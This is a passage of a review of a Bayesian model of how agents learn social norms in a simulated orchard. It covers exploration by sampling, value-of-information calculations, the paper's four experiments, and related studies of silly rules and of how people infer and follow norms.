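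With sanctions, a newcomer can test a rule by breaking it. In the learning phase of *NormGym*, Li and colleagues mark any agent that has just violated the norm with a red cross, and give the newcomer a record of the steps at which it was itself penalised. If shouting in the orchard were equally reliable, with p = 0.9, g = 1 and C = 2, taking one apple as a test would have an expected net loss of 0.8. But there is a 10 percent chance that nobody would shout, and the newcomer could then take every later apple too. If a similar apple turned up at every step, those later apples would be worth 9 at a discount factor of 0.9. A 10 percent chance of them would be worth 0.9, slightly more than the expected loss, so the test would be worth running. If an apple turned up only every second step, that chance would be worth 0.43, and the newcomer should not run the test.

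A sampling agent makes no such calculation. It would take the apple in 10 percent of periods in either case, even if it were about to leave the orchard. Russo and colleagues illustrate the same weakness with a gambler who plays while waiting for friends. If his friends may arrive before he could try every lever, he does better to stay with the best of the first few.

The advantage of sampling over acting on an average depends on what the agent can learn by acting. *A Bayesian Sampling Approach to Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Asmuth, Li and colleagues, 2012) compares scores on a game with five positions in a row. One action moves the player towards a large reward at the far end, the other returns it to the start for a small reward, and sometimes the game swaps the two. The paper's program, BOSS, draws several possible versions of the game and acts on the most favourable combination.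 With a single unknown swapping rate, BOSS scored 3,657 and a player that used the average of its beliefs scored 3,642, both close to the best possible 3,677. When the two actions could have different rates, BOSS scored 3,651 and the averaging player 3,257. With far more unknowns, the averaging player scored slightly higher, 3,078 to 3,003. There is less to gain from sampling in Oldenburg and Tan's orchard than in any of these games, because the newcomer can learn the rules without touching an apple.

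### How long to keep a draw

A sampling agent also needs a value for K, the number of steps it keeps each draw. An agent that redraws too rarely acts on old beliefs, while redrawing too often makes it abandon plans halfway, which Asmuth and colleagues call "thrashing". They cite earlier advice to keep each draw for about as many steps as the agent needs to plan ahead. Oldenburg and Tan's agents plan 20 steps ahead but redraw after 10 or 15, so they may drop the rules a plan assumes before completing it.

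Russo and colleagues give an example in which a reward lies at one end of a long row of positions, and the agent starts in the middle without knowing which end. If the agent draws a new guess at every step, it wanders back and forth, and with the reward ten steps away it needs more than a thousand episodes on average to reach it once. An agent that keeps one guess for a whole episode learns which end has the reward in the first episode.

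*(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) therefore draws one possible world at the start of each episode and follows the best plan for it until the end. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) likewise recommends keeping the same plan until the task is complete, if the task ends when the agent reaches a goal. Obligation-oriented planning is such a task. A cleaner that drew again only after cleaning the river would avoid one of the problems that Oldenburg and Tan suspect made obligations die out under sampling.

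Another remedy is to have the agent take its own later changes of mind into account when it plans. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) does this for an agent that divides its belief among ethical theories. Each theory has its own scale for how worthy an action is. An action's value under a theory depends on what will follow if the agent pursues its actual compromise among the theories, rather than that theory's ideal plan. However, the designer fixes the agent's degrees of belief in the theories, so the agent has no posterior to update. The theories also differ from norms in that they are rivals whose probabilities add up to 1.

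### Would the newcomer rather not know?

Suppose a resident offers to tell the newcomer, free of charge, whether the rule against taking neighbours' apples is real. The newcomer has p = 0.9, g = 1 and C = 2. Without the answer, an expected-cost agent would leave the apple. The answer is worth 0.1 to the agent because there is a 10 percent chance that the rule is not real and it can take an apple worth 1.

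Free information can never be worth less than nothing to an agent that follows equation 2. This is a derivation from the equation, not a result that Oldenburg and Tan report, though it applies a standard fact of decision theory. If r(a) is the ordinary reward of an action a, and c(a) is the violation cost if the rule is real, the best the newcomer can expect is

$$V(p) = \max_a\,[\,r(a) - p\,c(a)\,].$$

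For each action, the expression in brackets plots as a straight line against p. V is the highest of these lines at each p, so its graph can bend upwards but never downwards. New evidence will move p up or down, but the newcomer's expected change in p is zero. Because V never bends downwards, its average over the possible new values of p, weighted by their probabilities, is at least its present value. Here V is 1 at p = 0 and 0 at p = 1, so evidence that moves p from 0.9 to either 0 or 1 raises V from 0 to 0.1 on average. The same argument works for several rules at once.

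The argument holds only if the information changes nothing but the newcomer's belief. If the neighbours forgive ignorant strangers but punish anyone who has asked, then asking changes the cost of a violation, and the newcomer may be better off not asking.

The result can also fail if the newcomer's cost isn't proportional to p. Suppose a designer builds the threshold into the reward, so that a violation costs 2 if p is at least 0.95 and nothing otherwise. At p = 0.9 the newcomer takes the apple at no cost and scores 1. If it learns the truth first, it expects to score only 0.1, so under this reward the answer is worth −0.9 to it.

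| How the agent acts, and which cost counts | Without the answer | With the answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, by equation 2 | 0 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Sampling, by equation 2 | −0.08 | 0.1 | +0.18 |
| Thresholding, by equation 2 | −0.8 | 0.1 | +0.9 |
| Thresholding, by the threshold itself | 1 | 0.1 | −0.9 |

By equation 2, the threshold agent has the most to gain from the answer, because it makes the worst mistake without it. If the threshold determines its reward, it will also avoid evidence much weaker than an answer. With the likelihoods from the first example, one more walker leaving an apple would raise p from 0.9 to 0.96, above the threshold of 0.95, and the newcomer would have to stop eating. It expects this with probability 0.84, so it gains 0.84 of an apple on average by looking away. Once p is above 0.95, it wants the answer again, because only that could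 allow it to eat.

The simulated agents can't avoid information, because they see everything and don't choose what to observe. The problem would arise if a threshold agent could decide whether to ask questions and was trained on its own all-or-nothing costs. A designer can prevent this by using the threshold only to choose actions, and equation 2 to decide whether a question is worth asking.

### When a violation can't be undone

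So far the newcomer has had to act at once or not at all, but often it can wait. If it leaves an apple, it can usually take it later, but it can't put a picked apple back. Suppose that p = 0.3, g = 1 and C = 2. The break-even probability is 0.5, so an expected-cost agent takes the apple, for an expected gain of 0.4. But if it will learn the truth at the next step, it can wait and take the apple only if there is no rule. At a discount of 0.9, waiting has an expected gain of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.

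In general, if the answer will arrive after n steps and δ is the discount over that time (0.9 to the power of n), taking the apple now is better only if

$$p < \frac{(1-\delta)\,g}{C - \delta\,g}.$$

If the answer is one step away, the break-even probability drops from 0.5 to 0.09. It drops to 0.29 if the answer is five steps away and to 0.39 if it is ten steps away. The formula assumes the apple will still be there, and a newcomer that expects someone else to pick it has less reason to wait.

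Oldenburg and Tan's planner would miss the benefit of waiting even if it used expected costs, because it plans as if its present beliefs won't change. An agent could instead plan over its possible future beliefs as well as its future positions. Asmuth and colleagues note that this gives optimal decisions but is generally intractable, so designers have to approximate it.

A simpler safeguard is to bar risky actions before the agent chooses. Russo and colleagues suggest allowing only actions whose expected reward is above some floor. With a floor of zero, a sampling agent could take an apple worth 1 only if p·C were at most 1, whatever rules it had drawn. If C were 100, it would have to leave the apple at p = 0.9, where an unrestricted sampling agent would take it in one period out of ten. The floor limits only the average outcome, however. At p = 0.005 the expected cost is 0.5, so the agent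 may take the apple despite a 1 in 200 chance of losing 100.

A cautious agent could also draw several sets of rules and obey every rule that appears in any of them. This reverses BOSS, which acts on the most favourable combination of its draws to encourage exploration. With five draws, the agent would comply with a rule of probability 0.3 in 83 percent of periods. But a newcomer with all 68 candidates still at probability 0.05 would obey about 15 of them at a time, which would make it hard to cross the orchard.

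## What happened when simulated agents used the model?

In 2024, Oldenburg and Tan ran four experiments with agents that used thresholding or sampling. In the first, one newcomer watched residents who knew the rules. The second compared orchards with and without rules. In the third, agents died and newcomers replaced them, and in the fourth, three newcomers shared an orchard with nobody to learn from. Each condition had 13 runs. They chose that number to detect large effects, of about 0.8 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed smaller ones.

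The orchard combines parts of three Melting Pot games: Commons Harvest, Clean Up and Territory. A field can dry out, and apples then rarely grow there again. Each agent has one of three appearances, "cleaner", "farmer" or "egalitarian", so a rule can apply to some agents and not to others.

### A newcomer among three residents

In the first experiment, an egalitarian newcomer spent 300 steps with a cleaner, a farmer and another egalitarian. At most five rules were in force, and the residents were certain of them. Two were prohibitions, against picking too many apples and against taking apples from other people's land. The other three were obligations, including the cleaner's duty to clean the river and the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. The newcomer counted as having learned a rule once the probability it assigned to that rule rose from 0.05 to 0.95.

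Recall here is the share of the real rules that the newcomer learned, and precision is the share of its learned rules that were real. The last two columns of the table turn these scores into approximate numbers of rules at the end of the episode. (They are rough because they combine averages over several runs.)

| Rules in force | Recall | Precision | Real rules learned | False rules learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
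| 1 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 1.6 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 2.5 | 11 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 3.3 | 12 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 4.2 | 9 |

With five rules in force, the newcomer found about four of them and added nine that weren't on the residents' list. With one rule in force, it found that rule just over half the time and added about nine others. Precision improves down the table mainly because there are more real rules to find, while the number of false ones stays between nine and twelve.

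The newcomer learned more false rules when it watched for longer. With five rules in force, it had learned roughly one real rule and one false one after 75 steps. After 225 steps, it had learned four real rules and eight false ones. The last 75 steps added about one more false rule and hardly any real ones. More evidence should correct a learner's mistakes if its likelihoods are right, so the likelihoods were probably wrong for some candidate rules.

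Oldenburg and Tan inspected individual runs and identified two sources of false rules, one of which was accidental regularities. For example, newcomers often learned that nobody may move while the river is more than 55 percent dirty. The residents had no such rule, but they cleaned the river regularly, so it never got that dirty. By the truth condition discussed earlier, the newcomers weren't mistaken, because everybody keeps a rule whose condition never arises.

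It is less obvious why the newcomer's belief in that rule rose at all, since behaviour that is equally probable with and without a rule shouldn't change the odds. One possible explanation is that the ban would give agents a reason to keep the river clean, because they would have to stand still beside a filthy one. The newcomer would then count every act of cleaning as evidence for the ban, even though the cleaner was only doing its duty.

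The other source was logical overlap, the suspected side effect of the mean-field approximation. The scoring penalises overlap heavily. For example, anyone who follows the rule against taking apples from other people's land also follows the eight narrower versions that depend on how many apples are nearby. A newcomer that learned the general rule and recognised everything it implies would have a precision of one in nine, even though everything it believed about the residents was true.

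Overlap alone probably doesn't explain the figures, though. Five rules have more implications than one, so the number of false rules should have risen with the number of real ones, and it didn't. Oldenburg and Tan also tested an orchard with no rules, which would be the natural place to count accidental regularities. But because there were no real rules to find, both scores in their table are zero whether the newcomer invented one rule or twenty.

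The newcomer also missed the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. Its average belief in that rule was only 0.4 after 300 steps. The farmer had to chase the cleaner around the orchard to pay, and often failed. Oldenburg and Tan think the newcomer mistook a duty that was hard to fulfil for one that didn't exist.

The newcomer judges each of the farmer's steps by whether it leads towards the goal, so in principle it should recognise that the farmer is trying to reach the cleaner even if the farmer fails. But each step is weak evidence. With the discount of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, a farmer ten steps from a stationary cleaner is only about 8 percent more likely to step towards the cleaner than away from it. The newcomer may therefore have trouble distinguishing a long, unsuccessful chase from wandering. People are usually better at this.

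### Three hundred steps or several million?

Oldenburg and Tan contrast their newcomer's 300 steps with the millions that model-free learners need. A model-free learner learns by trial and error which actions are rewarded, without building a model of how the world works. The difference in experience is very large, but the two kinds of learner start with different knowledge.

The newcomer begins with a reasonably accurate model of the orchard and the other agents, including what an apple is worth to them. It also knows how to plan a route and has a list of 68 candidate rules that includes every real one. A model-free learner has to learn all of this, starting with how to reach an apple. In work on sanctions, such as that of Vinitsky and colleagues, it also has to learn whom to punish. In Oldenburg and Tan's experiments, no agent punishes another, and the newcomer has a built-in preference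 for following the rules. Oldenburg and Tan didn't run a model-free learner in the same orchard, so the comparison is between different tasks as well as different methods.

The newcomer takes few steps but also needs more computing time, according to the paper. It has to keep 69 plans up to date for each of the three residents, or about 200 in all. This tradeoff suits a robot in a care home, where every mistake annoys somebody and computing is cheap, but only if somebody can write the list of candidates.

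### Did the rules make anyone better off?

The second experiment compared an orchard where the residents followed all five rules with one where they had none. Oldenburg and Tan measured the total reward of all four agents and the share of fields that had dried out. With the rules, total reward kept rising throughout the episode and few fields dried out. Without them, fields dried out quickly and total reward did not rise as steadily. They present these results in graphs and give no numbers in the text.

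The cleaning duty seems to account for most of the increase in total reward, which kept rising once somebody cleaned the river and more apples grew. The prohibitions on picking in thin patches had little effect, perhaps because the apples left to protect a patch went uneaten. Payment can't have added much to the total directly, since an apple is worth 1 to both the cleaner and the farmer. It changes who eats the apple, and might matter more if cleaners needed a reason to clean.

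This result is better evidence about the effect of the rules than about the effect of learning them. Three of the four agents knew the rules from the start, and the rules included one that solved the orchard's main problem. An agent that plans only 20 steps ahead has little selfish reason to clean, because it gives something up now and the extra apples come later and go to everyone. The orchard without rules was therefore likely to do badly. Oldenburg and Tan report the agents' rewards only as a total, so it isn't clear what the newcomer lost by obeying nine or so rules that the residents didn't have.

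### When is a set of rules stable?

Even good rules are of little use if people soon abandon them, so Oldenburg and Tan also define stability, starting from the idea of correlated equilibrium. For example, two drivers at a crossing can both follow a traffic light, and neither gains by ignoring it as long as the other follows it. The light coordinates their actions, as beliefs about norms do in a norm-augmented Markov game.

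A subjective normative equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium of this kind in which every agent i also expects to keep the rules that it believes in:

$$\mathbb{E}_{N \sim P_i}\bigl[\text{share of agent } i\text{'s future steps that comply with } N\bigr] \ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

The average is over agent i's own beliefs, P_i, so the condition can hold even when agents believe in different rules. One agent might be sure that taking neighbours' apples is forbidden, while another is sure that nobody may move while facing east. The condition holds if each follows its own rule and has no reason to stop. This is unlikely to last, because the first agent will sooner or later see the second take a neighbour's apple.

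If all the agents come to hold the same beliefs, they are in what Oldenburg and Tan call an objective normative equilibrium, where "objective" means only that the beliefs are shared. If their beliefs are only within some distance δ of each other, they are in a normative δ-equilibrium. A set of rules N is stable when the shared belief is concentrated on N.

These definitions don't require the rules to be good. An agent complies when p·C exceeds what it could gain from a violation, and in the orchard that gain is limited. If an agent can eat at most one apple per step, its reward per step lies between −0.01 and 0.99. With a discount of 0.9, the best possible future is then worth 10 more than the worst. At p = 0.95, a violation cost of 10.6 is therefore enough to make any prohibition on the list worth obeying, if obeying it is possible.

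The first rule on the list forbids stepping onto any square that holds an apple. If C = 10.6 and every agent were nearly certain of that rule, the whole group would go hungry even with apples available. No agent would gain by eating after subtracting the cost of violation, and each would treat the others' restraint as further evidence for the rule.

A rule can also persist without high costs of violation. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) analyses norms that tell players in Markov games how to act on random signals from the environment. If following the norm gives each player the best expected reward, given the signals, the players are in a correlated equilibrium without any added cost of violation. Drivers have reason to obey a traffic light without such a cost because ignoring it may cause a crash, but agents would need one to keep following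 the rule against eating apples, since anyone who dropped the rule would eat better. A rule's stability in Oldenburg and Tan's sense is therefore not evidence that it benefits the people who follow it.

### Rules that outlive their keepers

The third experiment tested whether rules survive when the people who know them don't. Six agents shared the orchard, two in each role. Their starting ages were staggered, so with a lifespan of L steps one of them died every L/6 steps. A "child" with the same appearance took its place and started again at 0.05 for every rule. Three of the first six knew the rules. All the agents used sampling, and drew a new set of rules every 10 steps. (Each run lasted nine lifespans by the formula in the paper, which nevertheless describes this as three generational cycles.)

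The prohibition on picking too many apples survived even when agents lived only 50 steps and one died about every eight steps. A child could watch five others who were all supposed to follow the same rule, and it learned something about the rule each time one of them left an apple.

Obligations did much worse. Even agents with a lifespan of 600 steps didn't reliably pass them on, and the group eventually forgot every obligation it had started with. This surprised Oldenburg and Tan, because the newcomer in the first experiment had learned most of the obligations within 300 steps.

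One suspected reason is that a child had few chances to learn them. A young cleaner had only one other cleaner to watch, and could learn about the duty only when the river was dirty. Another may be that cleaners sampled their rules. If a cleaner on its way to the river drew a new set of rules without the cleaning duty, it went back to picking apples, and to everybody else it looked like a cleaner with no duty.

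This could make a rule die out over generations. Suppose that cleaning takes 15 steps, so a cleaner must include the duty in two consecutive draws to finish. A cleaner that gives the duty a probability of 0.9 will finish 81 percent of the time. If each later generation's belief equaled the share of jobs it saw finished, the child would finish 66 percent of the time, the grandchild 43 percent and the great-grandchild 19 percent. Bayesian learners don't simply copy the share they see, but their belief would also tend to fall. Prohibitions don't have this problem, because an agent can obey one for 10 steps without finishing anything.

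Forgetting may also reinforce itself. While the cleaners do their job, the river is rarely dirty, so a child sees little evidence for or against the duty to clean it. The clearest evidence comes after the cleaners stop, because the river then stays dirty, the duty applies at every step, and everybody sees them ignore it.

Oldenburg and Tan didn't test whether thresholds or longer draws would have preserved the obligations, so sampling may still explain their loss. They also suggest that norms may be evolutionarily stable in some conditions. That is a strong term for this experiment, since evolutionary stability means that a way of behaving can resist rivals. The children started with low belief in the norms, but all were fully willing to comply and none started with a rival rule.

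People can lose complicated norms even after learning them perfectly. In *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms*, Yu and Thompson (2026) had 1,348 people play a parking game in pairs. The two players each chose one of six spots at the same time. They paid heavily if they chose the same spot, and got a discount if they chose different spots of the same colour. Before playing, each player learned a procedure that an earlier pair had invented, and had to predict that pair's choices correctly. One procedure was to take the two cheapest spots of a matching colour and alternate who got the cheaper one.

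When players who had learned different procedures were paired and couldn't talk, some pairs settled on a simpler procedure. For instance, some dropped the alternation, so the same person always got the better spot. Pairs that could talk once, halfway through, largely kept the complex procedures. Oldenburg and Tan's agents can't talk. If an old cleaner could have told its child about the duty to clean the river, the duty might have survived even if the child rarely saw anyone clean.

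### Rules that nobody brought

In the fourth experiment, a cleaner, a farmer and an egalitarian started together, each with a probability of 0.05 for every rule. They drew new sets of rules every 15 steps, for 300 steps. By the end they had often agreed on several rules, although none had been in force at the start.

Oldenburg and Tan measure agreement with two averages of the probabilities that agents give a rule. If two agents give a rule 0.95 and the third gives it 0.01, the arithmetic mean is 0.64, but the geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is only 0.21. The geometric mean gets close to 1 only when all three agents give the rule a high probability. In the paper's graph, the arithmetic mean rises gradually and the geometric mean then climbs sharply, which suggests that one or two agents came to believe in a rule before the rest did. But the graph includes only the five leading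 rules that ended at 0.95 or higher, so its curves were bound to finish near the top. They are evidence of how the agents came to agree, but not of how often they did.

The paper lists the ten rules that emerged most often. It gives the frequency of the first as "0.61%", which can't be right for 13 runs, since one run is 7.7% of them. If 0.61 is read as a proportion, it fits 8 of the 13 runs, and the other figures on the list also fit whole numbers of runs.

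| Rule that emerged | Runs out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Don't move if the river is more than 55% dirty | 8 |
| Don't move if the river is more than 60% dirty | 8 |
| Egalitarians: clean the river if it is more than 30% dirty | 8 |
| Don't move while facing east | 6 |
| Don't take an apple that has no others around it | 5 |
| Don't step onto other people's land | 4 |
| Don't take apples from other people's land | 4 |
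| Don't move while facing west | 4 |

The original has two more entries, which repeat the 55 percent rule and the rule about lone apples at lower frequencies, so its exact order is unreliable. With so few runs, 8 out of 13 is compatible with a true rate of about 36 to 82 percent.

Some of these rules are useful. The cleaning duty keeps the apples growing, and leaving a lone apple uneaten may help a patch recover. The bans on moving beside a dirty river could again be accidental regularities. If they emerged in the same runs as the cleaning duty, the river may rarely have been dirty enough for them to apply. This would not explain the ban on moving while facing east.

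Because agents sample their rules, even an unlikely rule has a chance to start spreading. If three agents each draw new rules 20 times, and a rule's probability stays at 0.05, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one agent will try it in those 60 draws. The others then treat that agent's behaviour as evidence for the rule and become more likely to try it themselves.

Oldenburg and Tan suspect that built-in violation costs helped silly rules to emerge, which fits with how little agents gain by breaking such rules. An agent that may not walk while facing east can often take another route with a small delay, so a violation cost of 1 is more than enough to deter it from breaking the rule. The same cost only just matches the value of an apple, which an agent might gain by breaking a useful rule. Silly rules are therefore often easier to keep than useful ones, and the agents' updating does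 not favour useful rules.

### Regularities that people create by looking for them

Rules can emerge without a violation cost or random trials. Muldoon, Lisciandra and Hartmann (2014), in *Why are there descriptive norms?*, simulated 1,089 agents sitting in a 33 by 33 grid, all facing forward. Each could see only the agents in a cone in front of it, so those near the front had the most influence. The agents had to decide whether a new behaviour, such as a fashion, had become a descriptive norm. A descriptive norm is a pattern that people prefer to follow if they think enough others do, and nobody disapproves of those who don't follow it.

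An agent that sees n others, of whom T follow the new behaviour, multiplies its odds that the norm exists by

$$\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\right)^{2T-n},$$

where c is how reliably it expects people to follow a norm that exists and to ignore one that doesn't. Each follower cancels one non-follower, so above c = 0.5 only the difference between the two groups matters. The agent adopts the behaviour once its probability exceeds 1 − s, where s is its sensitivity to what others do. This is thresholding with a threshold of 1 − s.

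Muldoon and colleagues ran each simulation 100 times. The new behaviour spread through the whole group when the prior was high and the agents were at least moderately sensitive. It never caught on when sensitivity was low or the prior was very low. Surprisingly, norms emerged less easily when agents expected others to be very reliable.

Suppose an agent with a prior of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.7 sees four out of ten people following a possible norm. If c is 0.6, its belief that the norm exists drops to 0.31, just above its threshold of 0.3, so it joins in. If c is 0.9, its belief drops to 0.01 and it doesn't join in. People who don't follow the norm are stronger evidence against it when the agent expects near-perfect compliance than when it expects noise.

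Like naive learners in a crowd, these agents mistakenly treat each other's choices as independent. Muldoon and colleagues think this error helps to start norms, because it gives the first few people far more influence than anyone realises. They conclude that descriptive norms are a side effect of looking for regularities in the behaviour of people who are doing the same. This general habit works well on rivers and the moon, which don't change when somebody notices a pattern.

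Muldoon's agents have no violation cost, so a useless norm can emerge from belief and imitation alone. But the finding about low priors suggests that agreement in the orchard simulation depended on sampling. With priors of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.95, no newcomer would have tried a rule on purpose, and any agreement would have had to start by accident.

### Can a silly rule be useful?

Silly rules can be useful. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) begins with the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. On nine trips in one season, the men carried 402 arrows and used nine. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. They mock one man who makes his arrows too long and uses bright feathers. A machine that copied only the features that make an arrow fly would break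 the same rules.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish important rules, which directly benefit somebody else when people keep them, from silly rules, which don't. They suggest that silly rules give people more chances to see whether their group enforces its rules. In their model, members meet in pairs, one as the possible victim of a violation and the other as a bystander. If the bystander is a punisher, a would-be offender complies. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the rule is kept and loses 1 if it is broken. Under a silly rule, the victim neither gains nor loses, but still learns whether the bystander is a punisher.

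Membership is worthwhile only if more than half of the others are punishers, ignoring the small loss punishers take to identify themselves. Members can leave at any time. Encounters involving silly rules are added to the important ones, so if they make up 90 percent of the total, a member has ten encounters for every important one and learns ten times as fast for the same risk.

The simulations used groups of 100 agents, with 1,000 groups for each setting. In the first test, 60 percent of members were punishers, and everyone was already fairly sure of this, as if they had seen 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers. Under these conditions, silly rules only added costs, and groups with many silly rules shrank and collapsed sooner.

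In the second test the share of punishers was the same, but something had made members less sure of it. Their belief still averaged 0.6, but it now rested on the equivalent of only two observations. One meeting with a non-punisher would lower it to 0.4, whereas the confident members in the first test would have had to meet eleven in a row to fall below one half. Groups with many silly rules did better, provided members lost little by showing that they punish. About 75 percent of the groups in which 90 percent of encounters involved silly rules still existed after 250 time steps, with about 50 members on average. In groups with fewer silly rules, most members left before the rest could learn that the share of punishers had not fallen.

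In the third test, only 40 percent were punishers, so members were better off leaving. Groups with many silly rules collapsed faster, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count as a success. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) applies the idea to agents that learn by reinforcement and reports the result given in its title.

Oldenburg and Tan cite this work as a reason silly rules might help stabilise a normative system. But the argument doesn't cover the silly rules in their own orchard. Nobody there punishes anyone, so agents can't use a ban on moving while facing east to learn who would punish violations. At most, their experiment illustrates how a group could acquire silly rules that prove useful later, if it starts to enforce them.

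Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that a machine should distinguish silly rules from important ones, because it may not be able to keep them all. Every prohibition in the orchard has the same violation cost, so if an agent has to break either the ban on moving while facing east or the ban on taking a neighbour's apple, the rules give it no reason to break the first rather than the second.

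### Later versions of the model

Oldenburg and Tan released their code, but nobody seems to have published an independent replication by October 2026. More recent papers mostly cite the model as background, as Li and colleagues do in *NormGym*. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) lets language-model agents propose norms in their own words and vote on them, rather than using the model's fixed list of candidates.

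*Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (Li, Petruchik and colleagues, 2024) is the closest extension. It applies the method to a simulated clinic based on five years of records from a centre for vertigo patients in Rostov-on-Don. The aim was to keep agents from learning silly rules, which would be a serious problem in a hospital. The simulation had two real rules: doctors must use three standard tests, and they must attend a teaching session every 31 steps. There were also 30 decoy rules, and each experiment used six of them.

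The simulated doctors updated their beliefs by watching one another, much as in the orchard, but every 100 steps they also tried out their rules and adjusted their beliefs based on the results. After 5,000 steps, 20 doctors gave the two real rules average probabilities of 0.87 and 0.80, the highest of all the candidates. Neither would have reached Oldenburg and Tan's threshold of 0.95, but the doctors didn't believe strongly in any decoy.

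Doctors in the simulated clinic could identify the real rules by trying them out, because they earned 1 for keeping either real rule and lost 3 or 1 for breaking it. They could learn from these rewards as well as from their colleagues, a big advantage over the newcomer in the orchard, who had no such rewards. Li, Petruchik and colleagues acknowledge that agents still need a way to find useful rules without rewards like these to check them against. The method also smooths each update with techniques used to train neural networks, so the results are not strictly the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give.

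## Do people infer rules and weigh violations in this way?

Simulated agents are programmed to infer norms with Bayes' rule and to lose reward for violations. Finding out whether people behave like this takes two separate tests, one of how they infer norms and one of whether they comply more as they grow more confident in a norm. People might infer norms much as a Bayesian would and then ignore them, like a driver who knows the speed limit is 50 and drives at 65. Or they might comply more as their confidence grows, but get that confidence from gossip or wishful thinking.

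### Trays and litter

Tan and Ong tested how people infer norms by showing two illustrated stories to 200 people in the United States. The first story involves a possible obligation. Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant with a tray-return station and leaves the tray on the table. Casey, whom Bailey hasn't noticed, can ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. The second story involves a possible prohibition. Avery drops a crumpled piece of paper on a city street, and Darcy can ask Avery to pick it up.

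Some participants estimated how probable the norm was and what each character wanted before anyone in the story had acted. Others estimated how probable each action would be with and without the norm, and with and without the desire to do it. Another group, of about 50 people per story, judged how probable the norm and the desires would be if the characters acted in particular ways. Tan and Ong applied Bayes' rule to the first two sets of estimates and compared the results with this last group's judgments, without tuning the model to those judgments.

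Participants' judgments moved in the direction that Bayes' rule requires. They considered the norm less probable if Bailey left the tray, and more probable again if Casey then objected. They combined evidence from two people in different roles, as an observer should if a norm applies to everyone in the restaurant.

To apply Bayes' rule, an observer also needs a theory of how norms cause behaviour. Tan and Ong compared three theories that ordinary people might hold:

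- In the fully connected model, a norm influences both what people want and, separately, what they do. Avery might come to want clean streets because of the norm, or might still want to drop the paper but hold on to it.
- In the joint effect model, a norm influences actions but not desires. What Avery wants and what Avery ought to do are independent.
- In the desire mediation model, a norm influences actions only by changing what people want.

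When Tan and Ong asked about these links directly, the answers favoured the fully connected model. Participants thought a norm would change what the characters wanted, which contradicts the joint effect model. They also thought it would change what the characters did even if their desires stayed the same, which contradicts desire mediation. Comparing each model's predictions with participants' final judgments gave a less clear result. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

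| Model | Tray story | Litter story |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only, without a norm | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norm only, without desires | 0.384 | 0.461 |

In the tray story, the fully connected model did worst of the three, and no better than a model without norms. Tan and Ong say this result is hard to interpret. They suspect that participants held different theories and that the averages hid those differences. In the litter story, the fully connected model did best. The desire mediation model overestimated the norm's probability after Avery dropped the paper, because it attributed the act mostly to Avery's desire to drop it.

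Tan and Ong prefer the fully connected model partly because it has the highest average correlation over both stories, 0.939 against 0.931 for joint effect. The difference is tiny, particularly as each correlation seems to compare only eight average judgments, four about the norm and four about desires. If those eight were a random sample, a correlation of 0.944 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.71 to 0.99. A high correlation also doesn't mean that a model gets the size of each change right, since a model whose beliefs moved half as far as people's could still have a correlation of 1.

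The norm-augmented Markov game is closest to the joint effect model, since an agent's taste for apples is fixed and the violation cost is a separate term. If norms also change what people want, a newcomer who learned the residents' tastes in an orchard with a rule against picking would underestimate how much the residents would like apples without the rule.

### What a story can't test

Tan and Ong named the norm when they asked how likely it was to exist, so participants didn't have to think of it themselves or pick it out from 68 candidates. Many participants were also sure the norm existed before anybody acted, so seeing people comply couldn't make them much surer. Tan and Ong recommend repeating the test in a less familiar setting, where participants have no idea what the norms might be.

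They also didn't compare their models with a simpler rule of thumb. Someone who raised their estimate after compliance or an objection, and lowered it after a violation, would get the direction of every change right without calculating anything. The experiment is good evidence that people use both norms and desires to explain behaviour and that they pool evidence from different people, but weaker evidence that they do so in the proportions Bayes' rule requires.

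The norms Yu and Thompson used were procedures for choosing parking spots, which their participants couldn't have known beforehand. But participants read a description of the procedure before predicting an earlier pair's choices, so their success doesn't show how much they could have inferred by watching. Learning a norm also doesn't guarantee its use. Even when both partners had learned the same procedure and could talk halfway through, only 59 percent of pairs later used it faithfully.

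### A red light that nobody enforces

Experimenters can test whether belief affects compliance only if complying costs something. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, had people move a circle across a screen, past a red traffic light, to a finishing line. Participants started with money worth $1 and lost 5 cents every second. According to the instructions, the rule was to wait for green, which took 12 seconds, but participants would earn the most by moving as fast as possible. They typically kept $0.35 if they waited and $0.85 if they didn't. Breaking the rule harmed nobody and brought no penalty.

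The rule seems pointless, yet 65.6 percent of 7,732 participants followed it. Among people who went straight to the task, 70 percent did, compared with 58 percent of those who first had to answer questions about what each choice would earn. Gächter and colleagues conclude that many people follow a rule by default and reconsider when the cost becomes obvious. Hoeft et al. (2025) similarly argue that when the stakes are low, a legal norm simplifies a decision instead of adding another consideration to weigh. People who decide this way don't subtract p·C from their payoffs, though an observer could still describe most of them as having a violation cost above 50 cents.

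In another experiment, about 160 people said whether they would wait in each of five scenarios, which differed in the share of other participants who followed the rule. Their payment depended on their choice in the scenario that matched what earlier participants had done. Average compliance rose from 28.5 percent when at most a fifth of the others followed the rule to 56 percent when more than four fifths did. A second group considered the share of others who disapproved of violations, and its average compliance rose with that share from 35 to 56 percent. Individuals varied widely around these averages.

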